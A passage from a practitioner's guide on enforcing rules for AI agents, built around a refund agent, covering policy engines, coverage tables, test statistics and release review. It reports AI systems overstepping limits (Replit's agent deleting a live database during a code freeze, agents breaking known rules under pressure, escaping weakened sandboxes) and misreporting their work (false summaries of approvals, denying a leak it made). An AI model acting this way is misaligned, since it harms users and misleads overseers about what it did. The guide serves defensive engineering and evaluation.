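| Never overpay | Refund agent | Pays money back | One order | The order's refunds would total more than $500 | Software |
| Keep accounts safe | Refund agent | Changes | A payout account | Always | Software |
| Don't contact strangers | Refund agent | Sends email | An address | It differs from the one the customer wrote from | Software |
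| Respect privacy | Refund agent | Discloses | Details that identify someone | The recipient has no right to them | Someone with judgment |

To fill in the columns, the company has to decide what the vague wording left open. "Never refund more than $500" could limit each refund or the total refunded on an order. If it limits each refund, a customer with a $700 order can receive two refunds of $350. The company in this example limits the total.

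Software can check the rules about money, accounts and addresses just by comparing fields, but the privacy rule is harder to check. Suppose the carrier's tracking record for a customer's own parcel includes the note "left with Mrs. Okafor at number 14". If the agent passes this on, the customer learns where a neighbor lives, but also where to collect the parcel. A filter can find the name and house number, but it can't easily determine whether sharing them is wrong.

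The team can often replace part of a judgment rule with a checkable one. If the tracking tool returns only a status such as "delivered to neighbor", the agent can't disclose a note it never received. Some judgment will remain, since customers mention other people in their tickets too.

### Where a rule can sit

A rule can be placed in the prompt, the harness, a policy engine or the target system. A policy engine is software that checks a proposed action against written rules to determine whether it is allowed.

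| Place | What goes in | What it blocks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The rule, along with everything else the model reads | Nothing by itself, though the model may decline | Prompt injection, a conflicting instruction or a plain mistake by the model |
| Harness | The tool name and arguments that the model proposes | Calls that fail a check in its code | A call reaches the tool by another route, such as a shell |
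| Policy engine | The proposed call and the caller's identity, as structured data | Calls that the rules don't permit | A rule is wrong, a field is missing, or the calling software ignores the answer |
| Target system | The final request, together with the system's own records | Requests that break its rules, whichever agent sends them | It lacks context, such as what the customer wrote |

Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, makes policy decisions but doesn't enforce them. Other software sends it structured data and must act on the answer. If the harness treats a timeout as permission, prohibited actions will go through whenever the engine fails to respond in time, so testers should switch the engine off and confirm that refunds stop.

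The best place to enforce a rule is the system that has the information needed to check it. The payment system records how much the company has already refunded on an order, so it should enforce the $500 total. It doesn't have the address the customer wrote from, so the email rule belongs in the email tool or in a policy engine that receives the ticket's details.

Repeating a rule in the harness can still help. *Secure Agents*, a practitioner's post, recommends checking policy in a hook that runs just before each tool call, because the hook can return a reason the model can use. A bare refusal from the network looks to the model like a technical fault, and models are more likely to pick a more powerful tool after another tool fails.

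### A code freeze that existed only as an instruction

A well-known failure of a written ban happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with the coding platform Replit's AI agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing in the live system should change, but the agent deleted the live database (Fortune, 2025).

According to SaaStr, the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent then claimed that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin restored the data manually.

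Replit's agent was able to delete the data because it could write directly to the production database, though news coverage focused on the agent's statement that it had panicked. Development and production shared a single database, which the SaaStr team had not realized. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and no system outside the model blocked deletions.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes without risking live code. The agent would work in the development database by default. According to Replit's documentation, production databases run on Neon, a database service, and development databases have run on Replit's own infrastructure since December 4, 2025.

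Separation protects live data far better than another warning would have, because it removes the agent's default route to that data. It does not enforce a code freeze, however. SaaStr complained that even with the planning mode, users still could not stop an agent in its normal mode from changing code.

### Default deny and a rule for the refund agent

Under default deny, a policy engine refuses every request that no rule explicitly permits. If an engineer gives a refund agent a tool for editing payout accounts, the agent can't use it until someone writes a rule allowing it. The alternative, a list of forbidden actions, omits whatever its author didn't think of, so the agent could use the new tool immediately unless someone had already banned it.

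Cedar is an open-source policy language that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, uses in its products for agents. A `permit` rule allows an action and a `forbid` rule blocks it. Cedar denies requests by default, and a matching `forbid` overrides any `permit`. The refund limit could look like this, with amounts in cents:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
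  resource
) when {
  context.currency == "USD" &&
  context.amount_cents > 0 &&
  context.amount_cents <= 50000
};

forbid (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action,
  resource
) when {
  context has amount_cents &&
  context.amount_cents > 50000
};
```

The `permit` rule lets the agent request refunds of up to $500, though the refund tool still holds anything above $100 for the team lead. Default deny already blocks larger refunds, and the `forbid` rule keeps them blocked if someone later adds a broader `permit`. The `forbid` rule covers every action that has an `amount_cents` field. In Open Policy Agent, the team could write the same limit in its language, Rego, and would normally state the default refusal explicitly.

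Rules this short can still be wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example that limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the accompanying code permits only amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. AWS also offers a tool that turns plain English into Cedar. Its documentation warns that precision is essential and describes the limit in the same example as "less than $500". A sample test from AWS tries a $750 refund, which both versions would reject, so it could not reveal the discrepancy. A reviewer should ask for tests at $500.00 and $500.01.

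Cedar also evaluates each request separately, using only the information supplied with it, so two refunds of $350 on one order would both pass the rule above. To limit the total, the payment system has to enforce the limit or supply the amount already refunded so that the rule can add it to the new refund.

Cedar can allow a request even when one of its policies fails to evaluate, and it reports the error in its diagnostics. If the failed policy is the one that prohibits the action, the prohibition has no effect. The company should therefore set up an alert for these errors and treat each one as a fault in the control.

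Some engines can send an action to a person for review as well as allow or deny it. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes one in which denial overrides review, review overrides permission, and actions that match no rule go to review. In 60,000 synthetic cases, the engine allowed no prohibited actions. The researchers generated both the cases and the correct answers, so this result is little evidence of whether a company's own rules are right. Sending unmatched actions to a person is useful for an agent with varied work. Refusing them suits the refund agent better, because its work is so uniform that an unmatched action probably means something has gone wrong. Refusal also spares the team lead another request.

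### A coverage table

A ban is meant to prevent an effect, but the rule that enforces it usually names a tool, and another tool may be able to produce the same effect. A coverage table lists each prohibited effect against every tool to check for such gaps.

Suppose the next release of the refund agent adds two tools. `give_credit` adds store credit to a customer's account, and `update_ticket` corrects a ticket's fields. The team writes a `permit` rule for each, so default deny no longer blocks them.

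| Prohibited effect | Reading tools | `issue_refund` | `give_credit` | `send_email` | `update_ticket` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than $500 back on one order | No route | Payment system rejects it | **Gap: no limit** | No route | No route |
| Changed payout account | No route | No route | No route | No route | No route |
| Email to an address the customer didn't write from | No route | No route | No route | Code fills in the ticket's address | **Gap: can change that address** |
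| Disclosure of someone else's details | Return only the customer's own orders | No route | No route | Model's judgment | Model's judgment, if customers can see the ticket |

A $5,000 store credit would cost the company nearly as much as a $5,000 refund, though the company may not regard it as one. The `forbid` rule was supposed to catch new tools like this, but it fails because it checks `amount_cents` and the engineer named the new tool's field `value`. Renaming the field would fix this case. Having the payment system count credit and refunds together would also cover the next tool that gives customers money.

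The email gap involves two calls that each pass their own check. The agent changes the address on the ticket, and `send_email` then correctly fills in the new address. To close the gap, the team could record the customer's address in a field that no tool can edit when the customer opens the ticket, and send email only to that address.

Someone also has to check each "No route" entry, preferably by asking the tool's owner and then trying it. A shell would need its own column, with a possible gap in almost every row.

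### How often models break the rules

Where the table lists "model's judgment", the reviewer needs to know how often models break rules without an attacker's help. Tian, Wang and colleagues found that a correct decision can lead to a violation later in the same session (*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, 2026).

The experiment covered 13 open-weight models from nine developers, all small enough to run on one graphics processor. Each model worked through a queue of ten requests to delete files, approve refunds or remove software packages. In the refund task, the model was not allowed to approve a refund over $200 unless a manager had approved it. The seventh request was always forbidden, such as a refund over $200 that no manager had approved. The third was either an ordinary request or an allowed request that resembled a forbidden one, such as a refund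 over $200 that a manager had approved. The two versions of each queue were otherwise identical, so any difference at the seventh request came from the third. The task prompt didn't state the rule, and the models had to work out from each record whether the request was allowed.

All 13 models broke the rule more often after the look-alike, although the increase was tiny for some. The table shows six of the models, with results pooled across the three kinds of task.

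| Model | Violations after an ordinary request | Violations after a correctly approved look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.0% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5% | 23.4% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0% | 0.3% |

These figures come from the settings that showed the largest effect for each model, mostly with reasoning off, so they are closer to a worst case than an average.

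In a separate test, Qwen3.5-4B was more likely to pay a forbidden $2,400 refund when the refund it had correctly approved earlier was larger. It never paid the $2,400 without an earlier approval, but it did so in 13.5% of runs after approving a $210 refund and in 56.2% after approving one of $2,150.

The models seemed to carry their earlier decision over instead of checking the new request. When Tian and colleagues edited the history so that the model had skipped the look-alike, it became more likely to skip the forbidden request as well. In one run, Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its final summary that a manager had approved both large refunds, although only one had been approved. Without the precedent, it had asked whether to escalate the same $2,400 refund. An auditor who read only the summary would find nothing wrong. Testing each ticket in a new session would also miss the effect.

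Tian and colleagues then tried several remedies, and training worked best. They trained small add-ons for eleven other models on decisions from Qwen3.8-27B, which was barely affected. Violations after a look-alike almost disappeared, though for two of the models the improvement did not carry over to new kinds of task. Telling the models to check each item's status worked in one of two tests and made them ask the user more often. Having the same model judge each release again without the session's history helped most of the models tested, but also led to more questions and required an extra model call.

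Another remedy, a tool that looked up whether each item was really allowed, removed most of the effect. But Tian and colleagues note that a system with this information could simply block the action. The refund agent's company could do this by recording which refunds the team lead approved and having the payment system check that record.

Larger models also break rules, at widely varying rates. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models, including GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 97 workplace scenarios. In each, a user assigns a task and leaves, and the agent can finish only by breaking a rule. The approvers are away, so the right response is to stop and report. The rule appeared in an internal document or in the user's own instructions. Some runs also pressed the agent to finish, with an instruction to continue and up to six automated reminders.

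| Where the agent finds the rule | Violations without pressure to finish | Violations with pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When the rule was in a document and the agents were under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 14.4% and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. The agents had rarely missed the rule, which had appeared on screen before they started using the work tools in 98.3% of these violations. In a sample classified by another model, the agent had usually written the rule down before breaking it, and the most common reason for overriding it was the user's goal.

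These rates come from tasks designed to force a conflict, so ordinary work should produce far fewer violations. The comparison is still useful for the refund agent, whose rules should be in the prompt and not just in a policy document it looks up. The harness message "Continue until the ticket is resolved" should be removed, or at least reworded to let the agent stop and hand over to staff.

Lee and colleagues tested no closed models, but *SOCpilot* (2026) tested two, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 200 cybersecurity incidents. Adding the policy to the prompt slightly reduced violations by GPT-5.2 and greatly increased those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the violations involved steps that needed approval, and a deterministic check reduced the risk without reducing task coverage. Both models now have successors that may behave differently. But if the same text can have opposite effects on two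 models, a company can't assume a prompt rule will keep working when it changes models.

### Rules that only a model can apply

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarizes guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization. They write that "the model is never the control." They consider default deny on tool calls the most critical design pattern for agent security, and they want companies to filter data by the user's permissions before it reaches the model.

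AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* explains that manipulating the model cannot bypass a control that runs outside it. AWS has a commercial interest here because it sells a policy engine for agents, but the evidence mostly supports its position. Replit's agent ignored repeated warnings, and the agents in *Unfinished-Bench* broke rules they had just written down.

If "never" is taken literally, though, the refund agent's privacy rule could be enforced only by limiting what data the agent sees, because no field in an email marks a sentence as identifying. The guidance itself recommends filters that remove personal data from outgoing text, and AWS uses small AI models to detect prompt injection. A more defensible principle is that the model choosing an action should not be the only safeguard against a harmful one.

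Rules written in code can also be too strict. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested their engine on 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulation. Two people judged the cases independently and agreed on all of them. The rule engines were more cautious than the people, and Gemma 4 31B, an open language model, matched the human decisions more closely. The sample is small, and closer overall agreement doesn't mean the model's mistakes were harmless. AWS expects that specialized agents might eventually replace some deterministic controls, but that some fixed limits will remain for the foreseeable future.

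For the privacy rule, the company could have a separate model read each outgoing email and either let it through or send it to staff. This model should only be able to add restrictions, so an email it wrongly approves still goes through the address check, and the model cannot authorize a $700 refund. It will sometimes miss a disclosure, and a customer's ticket could contain text designed to mislead it too.

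The release evidence should therefore list the privacy rule separately from the bans that software enforces, with the rate at which disclosures got through in testing and the name of the person who accepted that rate.

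## Test results and how much they show

A disclosure rate for the privacy rule has to come from a test. A reviewer can conclude little from a figure such as 0.7% without knowing which version of the agent was tested, on which tickets and over how many runs.

### What a test record contains

A record that could support the release of the refund agent might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
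| Version | Release 2.3, with hashes of the assembled prompt and the tool definitions |
| Model | The exact model version named in each response |
| Tools and permissions | All five tools, with the credentials planned for live use. The $500 limit and the $10,000 daily cap are on |
| Environment | Copies of the order, email and payment systems, with invented customers |
| Scenarios | 60 tickets, including 20 with injected instructions that the developers had never seen |
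| Runs | Five per ticket, 300 in all, each in a new session |
| Scoring | Refunds counted from the payment system's log, with blocked requests listed separately. A model judges disclosures, and a person checks one run in ten |
| Failures | No requests above $500. Two emails repeated someone else's address |
| Discarded runs | Four, which timed out and which the team repeated |
| Known gaps | No long sessions, no tickets in Spanish, no attacker who reacts to the agent's replies |

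A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if anyone edits the text. The reviewer can use it to check that the tested prompt is the one up for approval.

The model row needs to record the version named in each response, because one name in the settings can stand for several models. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used language models as judges and called them all by the alias "sonnet". The logs later showed that claude-sonnet-5-5 had written 87 of the 90 sets of answers and claude-sonnet-5 the other three. Suppliers also switch models on purpose. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, Anthropic returns an answer from the older Opus 4.8.

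Discarded runs belong in the record because a team that decides after testing which runs count can leave out its failures. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a written rule. A run counts only if its record identifies the versions involved, its log is complete and it reached a final verdict. The software records the reason for each rejection. It admitted 930 rows of results and excluded 1,184, among them trial runs and diagnostics. Excluding more than half of the results would look alarming without the recorded reasons.

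The test conditions belong there too. Zhong and colleagues compared variants of a controller, the software that steers an agent's run, on a set of web tasks. In all 12 comparisons, one variant did better in clean conditions and another did better under moderate stress. The refund team should therefore run some tickets while the payment system is slow or failing.

### Why a result doesn't transfer

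Most published safety results describe a model without the buyer's prompt, tools or permissions. OpenAI has measured the effect of adding a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user. It tested its models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, first without the policy and then with it. The tasks were deliberately confusing, but each could be done safely.

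| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

A buyer who saw only the result for Sol tested without the policy would overestimate unauthorized transactions in the deployed product by a factor of about five. The policy's success on Sol might also lead a buyer to expect the same on Astra, but there it made little difference overall and none to data leaks.

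Testing with an older prompt causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Test results from before the edit about "the customer's account" don't show which false claims the refund agent pays after it. Some results still apply after such an edit, such as the payment system rejecting every $700 refund last month, provided nobody has changed that system since.

A test may cover a different version of a model from the one released. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi points out that METR, an independent evaluator, had tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a single model sold in two forms, one with extra safeguards, so test reports also have to state which form was tested.

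### What 300 clean runs can show

In the invented record, the model never requested more than $500 in 300 runs. That doesn't mean it never will. Suppose the agent fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

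```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. For 300 runs the bound is 1%, so 300 clean runs are compatible with an agent that fails on one in every hundred tickets, which would be 20 failures a day at 2,000 tickets a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean runs.

When a test finds failures, the record should give a confidence interval as well as the failure rate. For instance, three requests for $700 in 200 runs is a rate of 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 4.3%.

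The formula also makes the refund team's result look better than it is, because the 300 runs use only 60 different tickets. If the agent always handles a given ticket the same way, the four repeats of each ticket add no information about new tickets, and the bound is 3/60, or 5%. The right bound is probably between 1% and 5%. Repeats are still useful because they reveal tickets that the agent handles correctly on only some runs, but a team that wants a tighter bound needs more tickets.

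Both bounds apply only to tickets like the ones in the test. If a third of real customers write in Spanish and all the test tickets are in English, the bounds don't apply to those customers' tickets, however many test runs are clean.

### Repeated attempts and attackers who learn

An attacker needs to succeed only once and can keep trying. If each attempt works with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *p* is 1%, the chance over 100 attempts is 63%. Sending 100 support tickets is easy, so a 1% failure rate that sounds tolerable for ordinary customers gives poor protection against a determined attacker.

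The assumption that attempts are independent fails against an adaptive attacker. Someone whose ticket gets the reply "a supervisor has to confirm this" learns what to fake in the next ticket, so the chance of success rises with each attempt. Once a wording works, the attacker can reuse it from other accounts or sell it. A test that sends 100 prepared messages and ignores the replies will understate this risk.

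The formula can also be wrong in the other direction. According to VentureBeat, a single injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If every attempt had that chance independently, the chance of at least one success would exceed 85% within ten attempts and be almost 100% by the 200th. The measured rate at 200 attempts was 78.6%. Most likely, the average combines tasks where the attack succeeds almost at once with others where it keeps failing however often the attacker tries.

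So a team should measure attack success rates at several attempt counts, say 1, 10 and 100, rather than calculate them from the one-attempt rate. It should also record whether the attacker could see the agent's replies.

### The figures in the system cards

Developers publish the results of such tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The refund company can use these results to choose a model, provided it reads the test conditions along with the percentages. The table gives prompt-injection results, with a dash where the safeguard setting is unclear.

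| Model | Attacks | Attempts | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 from Gray Swan, in coding, tool use and computer use | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 15 | – | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks in outside content | Rate per query | – | 0.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding | 200 per scenario | – | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding in a constrained environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
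| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |

The Astra and Sol figures come from OpenAI, whose September card includes the test by Gray Swan, a company that specializes in attacking AI systems. Digital Applied (2026) took the Fable 5 figure from Anthropic's June card and gives 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. In the same card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result to date on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Several newer models have replaced Opus 4.6, whose results date from February, so those results are more useful for showing how results vary than for judging current risk.

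The rates in the last column come from different kinds of tests, so it would be a mistake to rank the models by them. Opus 4.6 has both the best and the worst figure in the table, and safeguards were off for both. The best comes from a constrained coding environment and the worst from a graphical interface, where, according to VentureBeat, the model also had extended thinking on. Astra's two figures differ by a factor of 40. The number of attempts explains part of the gap, but with a 0.21% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts is only about 3%, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably also harder to resist. The rates also measure different things, since one is an average over queries and another is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works.

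Tests of unintended actions, with no attacker involved, are also hard to compare. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox in more than 1,800 scenarios, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. OpenAI's overall figure for Astra with the confirmation policy is 3.0%, but it comes from office tasks that always had a safe solution, so its similarity to the Mythos 5.2 figure is a coincidence.

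A model's results can also depend on the kind of barrier it meets. After Codex's automated approver refused an action, Astra never tried to get around the refusal. When the barrier was an access error or a warning in the work environment, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. OpenAI ran both tests without its system-level safeguards, and the stakes in the second were mostly low. It cautions that a test with no failures doesn't show that a model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

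The model may also suspect that it is being tested, and more runs won't fix that. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. The refund team can make its test tickets as realistic as possible, but it can't be sure that the model treats them as real.

### One set of tasks in two laboratories

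Few published tests come close to the refund agent's ordinary work. One that does is a joint project by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, reported in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026). The testers gave the agents 12 routine office and customer-service tasks, with no attacks, and checked whether the agents leaked data while doing them.

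The institutes agreed on the tasks and scoring criteria, then each built its own test environment. Three unnamed models, two closed and one open, ran every task ten times in each environment, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth model played the user and judged the results, using 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions per task, such as whether an email contained an API key.

No model was reliable. The share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe ranged from 15.0% to 58.3%, depending on the model, task set and environment. Agents usually met most of the individual criteria, but one leaked detail is enough to fail a run. Agents could also do the task correctly and still be unsafe. On a task about a delayed delivery, two models met every correctness criterion in Singapore's environment but never completed a fully safe run.

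In one task, a customer with an internal risk flag requested a refund, and the agent was supposed to pass the case to a supervisor without revealing the flag. In one run, the agent noted in its reasoning that it must not share the flag, but then sent the customer a message listing the "critical" risk level, the watchlist status and the concerns about past refunds. Afterwards it reported that it had revealed none of this, so a tester who scored the agent's summary would have recorded a pass.

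Other agents reported actions that never happened. One reported seeing a payment confirmation that its browser had not shown, then added two flights to the user's calendar based on that. The refund data in the refund agent's test record therefore comes from the payment system's log.

Both institutes ran the same tasks on the same models, so the results also show how much the test environment affects them. These are the shares of runs on Singapore's six tasks.

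| Model | Fully correct, Singapore's environment | Fully correct, Korea's environment | Fully safe, Singapore's environment | Fully safe, Korea's environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% | 41.7% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 100% | 98.3% |
| C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% |

Model B was correct most often in one environment and least often in the other. It led in safety in both, but that lead depended on the tasks. On Korea's six tasks in Singapore's environment, only 60.0% of Model B's runs were fully safe. Applying the formula to only the 60 perfect runs on Singapore's tasks would have put the failure rate below 5%, which is far too low for Korea's tasks.

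On most safety scores, an agent can look safe by failing early. If it never sends an email, for example, it can't leak anything in one. When an agent didn't get far enough for a safety criterion to apply, Baek and colleagues marked that criterion "not applicable" and left it out of the safety score. They reported that this happened up to 19.1% of the time. The refund team should do the same, and not count a ticket as a clean privacy result if the agent gave up before it opened the order.

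The simulated user and the judge both had faults. In one run, the agent said it couldn't find the booking details, and the simulated user invented a reservation number and a flight. The judge did better, and people who checked a tenth of the runs agreed with it on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's results and 95.6% in Korea's. Most disagreements concerned interpretation, such as whether an agent that never opened a file had handled its contents safely.

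### Grading the evidence itself

Reviewers often have to compare a sentence in a policy, a check in the code and a test result, each offered as evidence for the same safeguard. Naik and colleagues built AgentStripes to grade these different kinds of evidence. Their October 2026 model covers 40 capabilities of an agent release, such as whether consequential actions wait for approval. Each capability gets a rating from 0 to 3 for how good the safeguard is, and a separate grade for the evidence behind that rating.

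| Grade | Source of the evidence | Example for the refund agent's approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Could not be assessed | The assessor never received the refund tool's code |
| E1 | Documentation | The policy says that refunds above $100 wait for a team lead |
| E2 | Code or configuration | The refund tool contains the check |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | The team's logs show the tool holding a $300 request |
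| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can rerun | A customer reruns the tests |
| E5a | Runs in the assessor's sandbox | The assessor tries to get a $300 refund without approval |
| E5b | Tests by a third party independent of developer and assessor | An outside laboratory tries the same |

The separation is useful because code and behavior can differ. For example, a production setting may turn off an approval check that is in the code, and only a run would reveal that. A rule that exists only in the prompt can score at most 1, however well the team documents it.

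The ratings and grades together place a release on a scale from zero to seven stripes. A release can earn at most two stripes from documentation and code. Stripes three and four require the developer's own runs, five and six require tests that others can rerun or that the assessor carried out, and seven requires independent testing of every safety behavior.

Naik and colleagues tried the model on 30 public agent repositories. Three language-model judges read each repository, but nobody ran the agents. Eighteen repositories received a level: 17 got one stripe and the other got two. The remaining 12 stayed undetermined because the judges had not seen the files they needed. Those files existed, but each judge read a selection of at most 90,000 characters.

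The selection of evidence strongly affected the levels. When a second panel judged the same evidence, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same. When both the panel and most of the selections changed, only 11 of 22 levels matched, which is no better than chance. The panels still largely agreed on the capabilities they both rated, but the levels changed because a missing file could leave a required safeguard unrated. Human reviewers who each read a different part of a long evidence file could have the same problem, so the company should give them all the same list of documents and let them ask for more.

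The levels aren't ready for release decisions, as their inventors acknowledge. They set the thresholds by their own judgment and changed the rules after seeing the first results. Under the earlier rules, four repositories would have had two stripes. The judges came from a single model family, and no release has yet been through the upper levels. The ladder of evidence is useful without the stripes, because a reviewer can write E1 or E3 beside each line of the refund agent's file and see which safeguards nobody has tried.

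How much a high grade shows also depends on the number of tests. AgentStripes requires evidence that an agent resists injected instructions to include at least 20 attacks that the developer hasn't seen, each repeated at least five times without failure. If those 100 runs were independent, the agent could still fail on up to 3% of similar attacks. If the repeats add no information, it could fail on up to about 14%.

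## How security reviewers decide on a release

A grade beside each safeguard helps a reviewer decide whether a release may go into use. Companies make that decision at a release gate, a check that a version must pass first. No standard prescribes the steps for an agent, but the sequence below is one workable version. Its early steps resemble those in Salesforce's *How the AgentExchange Security Review Works*, which describes how the business-software company vets products for its marketplace.

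### The gate, step by step

| Step | Who decides | What they decide | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | The agent's owner | This exact version is ready for review | A change to any prompt, tool or scope |
| Completeness check | A review coordinator | The file has every item, all for the same version | A missing item, or a hash that doesn't match |
| Risk tier | A security reviewer from outside the team | How much evidence the release needs | A route to money or data that the team didn't list |
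| Automated comparison | Software, using rules the security team approved | Which declarations conflict or are missing | Proof that a rule misread the file |
| Human reading | The security reviewer, with each tool's owner | Which findings matter, and what the software missed | A test result that contradicts the reading |
| Fix or exception | The team makes fixes. The manager who would bear the loss accepts exceptions | Whether a flaw can wait | The end date, or a failure of the control that makes waiting safe |
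| Recorded decision | A named approver from outside the team | Approve, reject or approve with conditions | New evidence that a condition no longer holds |

The completeness check stops a reviewer from spending a week on the wrong version. At Salesforce, a separate operations team does this check, which typically takes one to two weeks, before the security testers see a product.

A risk tier is a category that sets how much evidence a release needs. OpenAI recommends ranking agents by what they can affect, which actions they can complete without another decision, and how hard the effects are to reverse. A company could use this ranking to define three tiers.

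| Tier | What the agent does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Reads harmless data and changes nothing | Documents and configuration |
| Medium | Changes internal records that staff can restore | The above, plus the team's own test runs |
| High | Moves money, discloses personal data or does other things that are hard to undo | The above, plus the reviewer's own attempts to break each firm limit |

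The refund agent belongs in the high tier. Other cases are harder because estimates of possible harm usually rely on untested controls. The reviewer should assume that a control such as the refund agent's daily cap doesn't work until someone has shown that it stops payments.

An exception lets a release go ahead with a known flaw. It needs a reason, an owner, a control that limits the harm in the meantime and an end date. OpenAI advises telling operators which boundary blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception, and it prefers time-limited permissions to permanent ones. The permission should expire automatically, because one that somebody has to remember to cancel can easily become permanent.

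### The review of the refund agent

Suppose release 2.4 moves refunds to a new payments service and adds the store-credit and ticket-editing tools. It also adds a sub-agent that advises on returns and connects to a logistics supplier's MCP server. The team submits this manifest, simplified here and not in any product's exact format.

```
release: 2.4
owner: head of customer support
purpose: answer order questions and issue refunds

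prompts:
  main: prompts/refund.md
  returns_adviser: prompts/adviser.md  # "Advise only"

tools:
  main:
    - read_ticket
    - read_order        # the ticket opener's own orders
    - issue_refund      # amount: any positive number
    - give_credit       # value: any positive number
    - send_email        # code fills in the ticket's address
  returns_adviser:
    - read_order
    - update_ticket
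  logistics_server: "*"

scopes:
  payments: payments.*
  shop: orders.read
  helpdesk: tickets.read, tickets.write
  mail: mail.send

approval:
  issue_refund: team lead, above $100

prohibited:
  - more than $500 back on one order
  - any change to a payout account
  - email to an address the customer didn't write from

tests: results/release-2.3
```

The coordinator sends the file straight back because its test results are from release 2.3, and none of those 300 runs could have used the new tools. The file also omits the model version. After the team reruns the tests and resubmits, the reviewers find five problems.

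| Finding | Fix | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` has no maximum amount | Set a $500 maximum in the tool's schema and the payments service | The schema checks one call at a time, so the payments service has to enforce the total for each order |
| The returns adviser's prompt says "advise only", but it can call `update_ticket` | Take the tool away from the adviser | The main agent acts on the adviser's reports, so a customer who misleads the adviser can still influence a refund |
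| The `*` accepts every tool the logistics server offers, now or later | List `get_tracking` by name | The supplier can still change how `get_tracking` works |
| `give_credit` has no approval rule | Hold credit above $100 for a team lead, and count it toward the $500 limit | The team lead may approve requests without reading them |
| `payments.*` allows changes to payout accounts | Ask for `refunds.create` and `credits.create` only | The agent can still pay undeserved refunds |

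Software could report all five findings from the text of the manifest, prompts and tool schemas. A person reading the second finding should also notice that an adviser with `update_ticket` could redirect the main agent's email by changing the address on the ticket. Removing `update_ticket` from the adviser also prevents this.

The reviewer can confirm from the deployed configuration that the adviser no longer has its tool and that the wildcard is gone. The other fixes, the amount limit and the approval rule, need testing, so the reviewer should request a $501 refund and a $300 credit in the test environment.

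Suppose the new payments service doesn't yet offer anything narrower than `payments.*`, and the team requests an exception. The record of the decision might read:

```
release       2.4, with hashes of prompts, tools and settings
tier          high
decision      approved with one exception
exception     payments.* until narrower scopes exist
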